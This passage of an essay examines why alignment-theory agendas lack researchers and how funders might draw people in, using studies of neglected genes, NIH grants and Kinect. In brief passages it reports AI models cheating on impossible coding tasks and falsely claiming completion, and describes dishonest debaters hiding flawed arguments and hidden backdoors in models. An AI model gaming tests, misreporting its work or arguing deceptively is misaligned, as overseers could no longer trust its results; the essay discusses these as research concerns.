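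Researchers have practical reasons to choose familiar proteins. Isserlin and colleagues point out that grant reviewers expect preliminary data and a clear connection to existing knowledge, and may dismiss a proposal on an unknown protein as a "fishing expedition". A student can also learn the methods for a familiar protein from people in the same building. Stoeger and colleagues found the same imbalance even in work funded by grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reserves for exploratory research, where 5 per cent of genes accounted for half of the resulting publications.

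Neglected genes often turn up as hits in experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, from 2024, attention shifts to well-known genes when researchers summarise and write up their results, and later studies keep that focus. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reported in 2020 that researchers had ignored human genes flagged by genome-wide data on the disease unless those genes were already well studied. Because that paper appeared early in the pandemic, some follow-up work may not yet have been published.

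The gene studies therefore suggest that the reason an agenda is understaffed can change over time. An agenda can lack researchers at first because it is too hard or has no entry point, and later because of fashion, since the early difficulty left it short of mentors, grants and reviewers. Heuristic arguments could be going through this change now, since the physicist who visited ARC needed a personal invitation to learn that its problems had become concrete. But ARC narrowed its goal only in 2025, so it is too early to attribute the remaining shortage of people to habit.

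### The price of a new topic

If habit keeps researchers away from a solvable problem, funders can pay them to switch to it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated what that costs in medical research. Most scientists who apply to the NIH propose their own topics, but the agency also sets aside money for topics it chooses and issues calls for proposals on them. According to a former director of its mental health institute, one purpose of these calls is to open up relatively neglected fields.

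Myers used a text-comparison algorithm to score how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers. He then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depended on that similarity, the money available and the expected number of rivals. If changing topic had no drawbacks, people would keep applying to the calls until doing so was no more worthwhile than applying for ordinary grants. Myers (2024) explains in *The Economics of Science* that the calls offered larger awards and a better chance of winning, yet applicants did not compete this advantage away. The size of the remaining advantage indicates how much scientists need in return for switching.

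Moving a scientist one standard deviation away from their past work takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. Myers's examples suggest that, for someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing one against a monkey relative of HIV.

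The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Money mattered much less than similarity did.

These estimates are evidence against a simple fashion explanation, in which researchers would switch for slightly better pay. They do not separate the effects of equipment, specialised knowledge and the scientist's own tastes on the difficulty of switching. Single pieces of laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000. A theorist has no such equipment to replace, so moving a mathematician to corrigibility might be easier, but the years spent learning a different subject still matter. Students have invested less in a subject, so they should be easier to move than the established scientists Myers studied.

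Once researchers move, the change seems to last. Myers found that winners of the targeted grants continued in their new research direction and published at least as much as scientists with ordinary grants. This may be partly because the calls attracted more productive applicants. These grants also pay for a laboratory for years, whereas an ELK prize was a single payment.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed academics nationally and offered them hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. An untenured newcomer might therefore need a secure post as well as a longer grant before taking on a problem that could yield nothing.

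### Cheaper tools and easier access

Economists have also studied cases where a topic became easier to start on while the official rewards stayed the same. In November 2010 Microsoft released Kinect, a $150 sensor that let people control video games by moving their bodies. Within a week a Spanish student had written software that connected it to an ordinary computer. Until then, motion-sensing researchers had used 3D cameras costing $10,000 to $20,000 or worked out depth from flat images, and had written complicated programs to clean up the data. Kinect did much of this work itself. Microsoft had not designed it for research, so its release was close to a natural experiment.

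Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, followed computer scientists and electrical engineers for four years before and after the launch. They matched each person who worked on motion sensing with similar people who did not. After the launch, researchers already in the area published 9 per cent more than their matches. Those who came from other areas went from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while their matches' output fell slightly, a relative gain of 65 per cent. One of these newcomers, who had worked on sound waves, began using audio and video together to detect seizures in infants.

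The figure for outsiders probably overstates the effect. Furman and Teodoridis counted as outsiders only people who went on to publish on motion sensing, which leaves out anyone who tried Kinect but published nothing on the subject. Their count of new authors avoids this problem. Among people publishing for the first time in the database, the share with a motion-sensing paper rose from 1 per cent in 2010 to 2.5 per cent in 2014. But that comparison has no control group, and Kinect was fashionable, with more than eight million sold in two months.

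Price alone probably does not explain the change. Furman and Teodoridis think it mattered more that a novice could use Kinect's output without specialist programming. Kinect left much of machine vision unsolved and worked poorly in bright sunlight, but newcomers could do useful work without waiting for a solution to the central problem, as the entry-point explanation would predict.

A second case concerns permission to use an existing tool. In the late 1990s the NIH reached agreements that made it cheaper for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) traced later research based on the papers that had introduced particular mice, and compared mice covered by the agreements with mice that were not. Research using the covered mice increased, mainly because people took it in more varied directions. The published version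 adds that new researchers entered and that the supply of new engineered mice did not fall, even though easier access might have reduced the incentive to make them.

The receptor, Kinect and mouse studies all favour the entry-point explanation over one based on pay or prestige, though in each case somebody had already made a working tool.

### Where the comparison with alignment theory fails

Alignment theory has few tools of this kind. A chemical probe works in any competent laboratory, and a researcher can check Kinect's depth readings with a tape measure. Shared software plays a similar role in interpretability, as the starter kit for ARC's contest did for one kind of estimation problem. For ELK, the most useful tool would be a reliable way to tell what a model internally represents, but building it would require solving ELK. A funder can pay a chemist to make probes for neglected proteins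 without knowing what those proteins do, but can't commission the ELK tool without also asking for a solution to ELK.

Language models may be the closest equivalent theorists have to the Kinect, since they now do a good deal of mathematics and programming that once took specialist training. But they help most with problems that someone has already stated precisely, and mechanistic anomaly detection is not yet one of them.

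Progress is also harder to measure in alignment. Most of these studies count papers, which is reasonable for genes because, as Stoeger and colleagues note, most protein-coding genes have some biological role. A careful study of a neglected gene will usually find something real. The central question of a formal alignment agenda, however, may be badly posed or have no answer. Counting publications would also have made the sparse autoencoder boom look like a success. The gene studies are good evidence that solvable questions can stay neglected for decades, but they cannot show that any particular neglected question is solvable.

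The fields also differ in size. Furman and Teodoridis had more than 22,000 motion-sensing researchers in their sample before matching, enough to detect a 9 per cent change in output. Arb Research listed five outputs for heuristic arguments in 2025, so a 9 per cent change there would be less than half an output. In a group that small, the arrival of one good mentor could matter more than any of the average effects in these studies.

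Finally, these changes took years. The receptors' order of popularity developed over about 15 years, and Stoeger and colleagues estimated that at the current pace biologists would need at least five decades to study every gene sufficiently. Kinect had a faster effect, raising the share of new authors in motion sensing by about a third in the first full year, but it was a finished product that anyone could buy. If superintelligence is as close as Christiano thinks it may be, a method that took a decade to spread among biologists might bring in researchers too late to help.

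## What each explanation implies for moving researchers

A funder who wants to help an understaffed agenda can increase the rewards for working on it, pay its experienced researchers to prepare problems for newcomers, or stop recruiting and support the few people already there. The best choice depends on why the agenda is understaffed.

If an agenda is understaffed because it is unfashionable, funders should pay for what popular agendas already offer, such as salaried posts, supervisors and a respected place to publish. The funding also has to last, because someone who leaves a job in interpretability for a two-year grant takes a risk that a five-year commitment would remove. Offering starter problems without posts would achieve little, because people would solve one and return to paid work.

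If the agenda lacks entry points, its experienced researchers need paid time to divide the central problem into parts, explain them and answer questions. Hiring first would be a serious mistake, because twenty recruits with nothing to start on would use up the time needed for this preparation and then move to neighbouring topics.

If the problem is too hard, a funder does best to keep a few experts on long grants and ask them to record exactly where each approach failed. Recruiting twenty people would use up several years of each person's career. Keeping an agenda small when it could have absorbed more people is the opposite mistake, and it is easy to overlook because nobody sees the results those people would have produced. It can also drive away the experts, some of whom were looking for grants after they left MIRI in 2024.

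### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a funder is deciding whether to move 20 researchers to a small agenda for two years. All the numbers here are invented. Each researcher would produce 1 unit of value in their present job over that time, so moving them means giving up 20 units. If the agenda is understaffed only because it is unfashionable, each would produce 3 units there. If it lacks entry points, each would produce 0.5 units, or 2.5 if veterans have prepared problems for them. Preparing those problems would reduce the veterans' own research by 5 units. If the central problem is too hard, the recruits would produce nothing.

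The funder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the cause is fashion, a 40 per cent chance that it is a lack of entry points, and a 40 per cent chance that it is the difficulty of the problem.

| Choice | Gain if fashion | Gain if no entry points | Gain if too hard | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit now | 40 | −10 | −20 | −4 |
| Prepare, then recruit | 35 | 25 | −25 | 7 |
| Recruit nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

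Preparing and then recruiting is the best choice. Compared with recruiting at once, preparing first gains 35 units if newcomers lack entry points and loses 5 if they don't, so it is better whenever the chance that they lack them exceeds 12.5 per cent.

The main risk is that the problem is too hard, and a contest costing 1 unit might provide some evidence of whether it is. Suppose the chance of good entries is 80 per cent if the problem is within reach and 30 per cent if it is too hard, since even then people may be able to answer the contest's bounded question. The overall chance of good entries is 60 per cent. If they arrive, the probability that the problem is too hard falls to 20 per cent, and preparing and recruiting is worth 17.7 units. If they don't, that probability rises to 70 per cent, the same plan is worth −9 units, and the funder should recruit nobody. Running the contest first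 therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 17.7 − 1 = 9.6 units, compared with 7 without it.

The contest has value only because a bad result would change the funder's decision. Suppose the funder varies the probability that hardness is the explanation, while keeping fashion half as likely as a lack of entry points. The funder would recruit even after poor entries if the probability of hardness were below about 24 per cent, and would recruit nobody even after good entries if it were above about 75 per cent. After accounting for its cost, the contest is worth running only if that probability is between about 29 and 72 per cent.

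Good entries would not show whether fashion or a lack of entry points had kept people away, but knowing the cause would hardly matter in this example. After good entries, there is a 27 per cent chance that fashion was the cause. If it was, knowing that would save 5 units of preparation, so the information would save about 1.3 units on average.

### Rewriting alignment questions for other fields

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has made the largest attempt to supply entry points. Its alignment team takes a proposed safety method and sketches the whole argument a developer would need to show that a system trained with it is safe. Each gap in the argument becomes a problem that specialists can work on without understanding the rest.

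The team began with debate between AI systems. Its argument has four steps: training has taught the systems to debate well, debating well means giving correct answers, the systems will behave similarly once they are in use, and being correct most of the time is safe enough. One gap in the second step is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest debater exponentially long to expose.

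In a newer version of debate meant to avoid this, one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asks theorists to prove that this slowness is unavoidable or find a counterexample, and to look for natural assumptions under which a fast algorithm would work. A complexity theorist can start on this without an opinion about AI risk.

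That list has ten problems on improving debate and two on heuristic arguments. One is to prove Neyman's no-coincidence conjecture. The other is to find methods for estimating the probability of rare events, and UK AISI would welcome even an algorithm far too slow to run. A section inviting entirely new approaches has no example problems. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* attributes much of the difference in detail to where its own researchers and their collaborators have worked. The list therefore helps newcomers most with agendas that already have active researchers.

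The alignment team thinks existing problems could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists, and that people could work on most of those problems in parallel. It also admitted that many problems on its list were "not concrete enough to work on yet".

One example is systematic human error, where people judging a debate may be reliably wrong about some subject and nobody knows which. A reader objected that any error counts as systematic if one models people in enough detail, so the problem can expand to include all of alignment. The team replied that a theorist can assume people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, then look for a form of debate that detects when errors of that size could change the answer. This gives the theorist something definite to prove, but real human errors may not be that limited.

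UK AISI also offered money through the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million that it launched in July 2025 with backing from governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The team shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60, or about 1 in 13 of all applications. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average grant was about £450,000, roughly twice the value of all the ELK contest prizes combined.

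Many recipients were established in other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the models it produces easier to predict. Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, will develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

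The response suggests that plenty of outsiders will apply when they are offered both money and questions framed in the terms of their own field. The project offered the two together, so their effects can't be separated. An application is also weaker evidence than a change of career. Myers found that medical researchers want a large payment to move even a short distance from their past work, and arranging questions by discipline lets people stay close to theirs. Some applicants may have used the fund's terms to describe research they were already doing. UK AISI announced the grants only in February 2026, so the recipients have had little time to produce results.

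UK AISI had promised a second round for summer 2026. It later announced in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An outsider who had started reading about alignment to prepare for that round now has a good reason to return to their own field.

### Posts, fellowships and neglected ideas

Members of the team that ran the Alignment Project have since helped found Resolution, an alignment theory non-profit that launched in June 2026 as Sequent. The other founders came from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded Resolution a $160 million grant, which it describes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* as its largest AI safety grant ever. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports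 that $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the group needs.

Resolution wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and pays well above academic and non-profit norms. It may cover heuristic arguments and agent foundations, among other areas. If these areas are understaffed because they are unfashionable, well-paid jobs are the remedy, and theory has never had them on this scale, so Resolution's hiring should be a useful test. If capable theorists stayed away mainly for lack of good jobs, Resolution should be able to fill its posts with people new to alignment. If it mostly hires from ARC and similar groups, the number of theorists working on alignment will not have grown much.

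Another new organisation, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, is bringing in senior cryptographers. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs; the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team. They want to repeat what happened in cryptography, where researchers stopped patching codes that others kept breaking and instead defined security precisely, then invented methods that met the definition. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Goldwasser among the Alignment Project's advisers. But she had been publishing on hidden backdoors in machine-learning models since 2022, so the project probably didn't cause her move.

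Newcomers who still need teaching have fewer places to go. Dovetail, a small research group in agent foundations, runs fellowships in mathematical AI safety. The organiser of an early fellowship turned away some applicants because they knew too little mathematics, and others because they knew too much for the organiser to help them. The main public results were a website and posts on LessWrong, including several explanations of existing work. This is modest research output, but newcomers need such explanations if the agenda lacks entry points.

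Dovetail (2025) then used a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, to offer ten-week places, extendable to a year, in a group of roughly four to six people. Fellows in a later cohort gave talks on their own projects. Santiago Cifuentes, for example, took a theorem that general agents must contain a model of the world and extended it to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe their whole environment.

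AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people, looked for neglected ideas. It had been using its consulting profits to develop brain–computer interfaces, and turned to alignment when it began to expect advanced AI sooner. It published ten directions it considered plausible and under-explored. One was to study how the brain produces empathy and use the findings to design AI systems that care about others.

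AE Studio guessed that people had neglected this work because they confused borrowing ideas from neuroscience with assuming that advanced AI will work like a brain. It also suspected that the field's many mathematicians and computer scientists saw little recent cognitive science. If so, researchers may overlook a solvable problem because of their training, even when working on it offers at least as much status and pay as other work. AE Studio also planned to lend its engineers to researchers who had more good ideas than time, which would suit an agenda whose experienced researchers already know what to try next.

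AE Studio's non-profit, the AI Alignment Foundation, believes that people "just haven't tried hard enough" to solve alignment. It now has funding from UK AISI, Anthropic and others. Only one of its four current projects, self-other overlap, was among the original ten ideas. It trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways. Although AE Studio was looking for neglected ideas, all four projects involve experiments on neural networks, and none is in the most neglected kind of research, which is theoretical work on ELK, heuristic arguments or corrigibility.

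Wentworth would change who gets recruited, favoring people with about as much training as a physics postdoc, mainly because they know so much applied mathematics. He thinks people usually begin to make progress on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that worked there. Some who replied doubted that recruiting physicists would be productive, and one thought a willingness to stay confused for years mattered more than technical skill.

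A physics doctoral student who answered Wentworth seemed to be the sort of person he had in mind. The student was convinced that AI was dangerous, used to starting projects without the necessary background, and willing to work for little money under somebody with a plan. But the student had no ideas for alignment research and knew of nowhere to apply except MATS. The statistical physicist who visited ARC had similar training and was working within days, because ARC's staff had chosen suitable problems in advance. So physics training may help a good deal once someone supplies a first problem, but recruiting physicists does not remove the need to prepare that problem.

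### Experts' time and the work left behind

All of these programmes compete for the same few experts. UK AISI offers its grant recipients an experienced researcher to discuss ideas with. An hour a fortnight for each of 60 projects would come to 1,560 hours a year, nearly one person's full working time. A large field can spare that person, but an agenda with five people would lose a fifth of its own research. Resolution acknowledges that funders already struggle to spend their money because experienced researchers are scarce, and that its own hiring may worsen the shortage.

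People who move also leave useful work behind. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, all from the UK AISI team that had attracted many outsiders. Their departure may be one reason why UK AISI is not repeating the programme. If so, the move that gave theory more full-time researchers also helped end its best recruiting effort.

In the invented example, the work each researcher abandons is worth 1 unit. If it were worth 2, the expected gain from preparing and recruiting would fall from 7 to −13, and it would still be slightly below zero after good contest entries. A funder could think well of the theory and still refuse to move 20 people who are doing good work on supervising AI systems. Recruiting from outside AI safety avoids most of this loss, because alignment loses nothing when a complexity theorist gives up an unrelated problem, though complexity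 theory may.

Entry points can also pull work toward whatever is easy to score. In another of UK AISI's debate problems, theorists can either remove a factor from a bound on how large the estimator must be or prove that the factor has to stay. Either result would be publishable but might not affect whether debate works with human judges. The sketched arguments partly guard against this, because people can use them to check which step a problem belongs to and whether solving it would make the whole argument more convincing. But someone has to keep checking, which again takes an expert's time.

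### What AI labour changes

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A 9 per cent success rate is very good when each attempt takes so little human effort, although a theorist who succeeded on that share of projects would soon lose their job.

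Suppose a theorist spends 20 per cent of a project deciding what to ask and 80 per cent answering it. If models make answering ten times faster, the project takes 28 per cent as long as before, and the theorist spends 71 per cent of that time deciding what to ask. Even with instant answers, the theorist would be only five times faster. A well-stated theory problem may need fewer people than it used to, which makes stating problems the scarce skill. ARC learned this when an OpenAI model refuted its conjecture about cumulative error.

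The theoretical groups are already planning around such models. ARC wants to hire an engineer to build better tools, make its use of AI more systematic, and secure access to models and computing power, according to *Returning to ARC*. RESI intends to use models from the start to test definitions and check proofs. Resolution still wants dozens of staff, partly because it thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that models lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove.

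The invented decision also changes if 4 recruits with AI models could do the work of 20, using computing worth 4 units. Including 4 units of abandoned work and 5 of preparation, the plan then takes 13 units in total. It gains 47 units if fashion was the cause, gains 37 if entry points were missing, and loses 13 if the problem is too hard, for an expected gain of 19. Its expected value would still be 3 units after poor contest entries, so the contest could no longer change the choice, and the funder might as well go ahead. But if the models' output were worthless, the 4 recruits would produce at most 12 units, and the plan would lose value whatever the cause.

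The value of that output depends largely on whether people can check it. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided research by how people evaluate it. Some work improves a metric, such as how often a model cheats. In ordinary science people can run another experiment, and in mathematics they can check the proof. In conceptual research they can only think and argue, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. For Carlsmith, conceptual research includes clarifying threats, formalising concepts and developing alignment methods that nobody can test yet. Much of the early work on all three agendas was conceptual in this sense.

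Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. He argues that AI systems could first do a huge amount of experimental alignment work, including experiments on which methods help people judge an AI's arguments correctly. People could then use the best of those methods to check conceptual work. Some evidence supports the first step. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports success on alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. But it covers only ten such failures, and it warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise.

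*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI output on conceptual questions could also do harm. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Models also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. The paper cites early signs of trouble from tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

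Combining results is also difficult, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three studies support the safety of a new system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 per cent. If all three rely on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 10 per cent. In most sciences a later experiment would expose the mistake, but in alignment research a developer might already have released a dangerous system by then.

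Irving and Pfau helped write that warning and then founded Resolution, which relies heavily on automation. Resolution argues that combining theory with experiments gives researchers two ways to catch false progress, though its founders admit that this may not work in time. Christiano has a similar concern. He thinks that if current safety methods are failing, conceptual research by AI may still be "slop", and people will be too busy with immediate threats to make up for it. He therefore wants ARC to do as much of the conceptual work as it can in advance.

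If Christiano is right, the people most worth moving are those who can turn a vague question into one that a model or an outside specialist can answer. But researchers usually learn to do this by solving problems a mentor has chosen, and models may now solve many of those sooner. Resolution does not plan to hire people who need much mentoring, and concedes that this may reduce opportunities for them. If superintelligence arrives within two or three years, training them would probably take too long to help. If it takes ten or fifteen years, the agendas would need new people to replace their current experts, and programmes like Dovetail's could be worth far more than their first results suggest.
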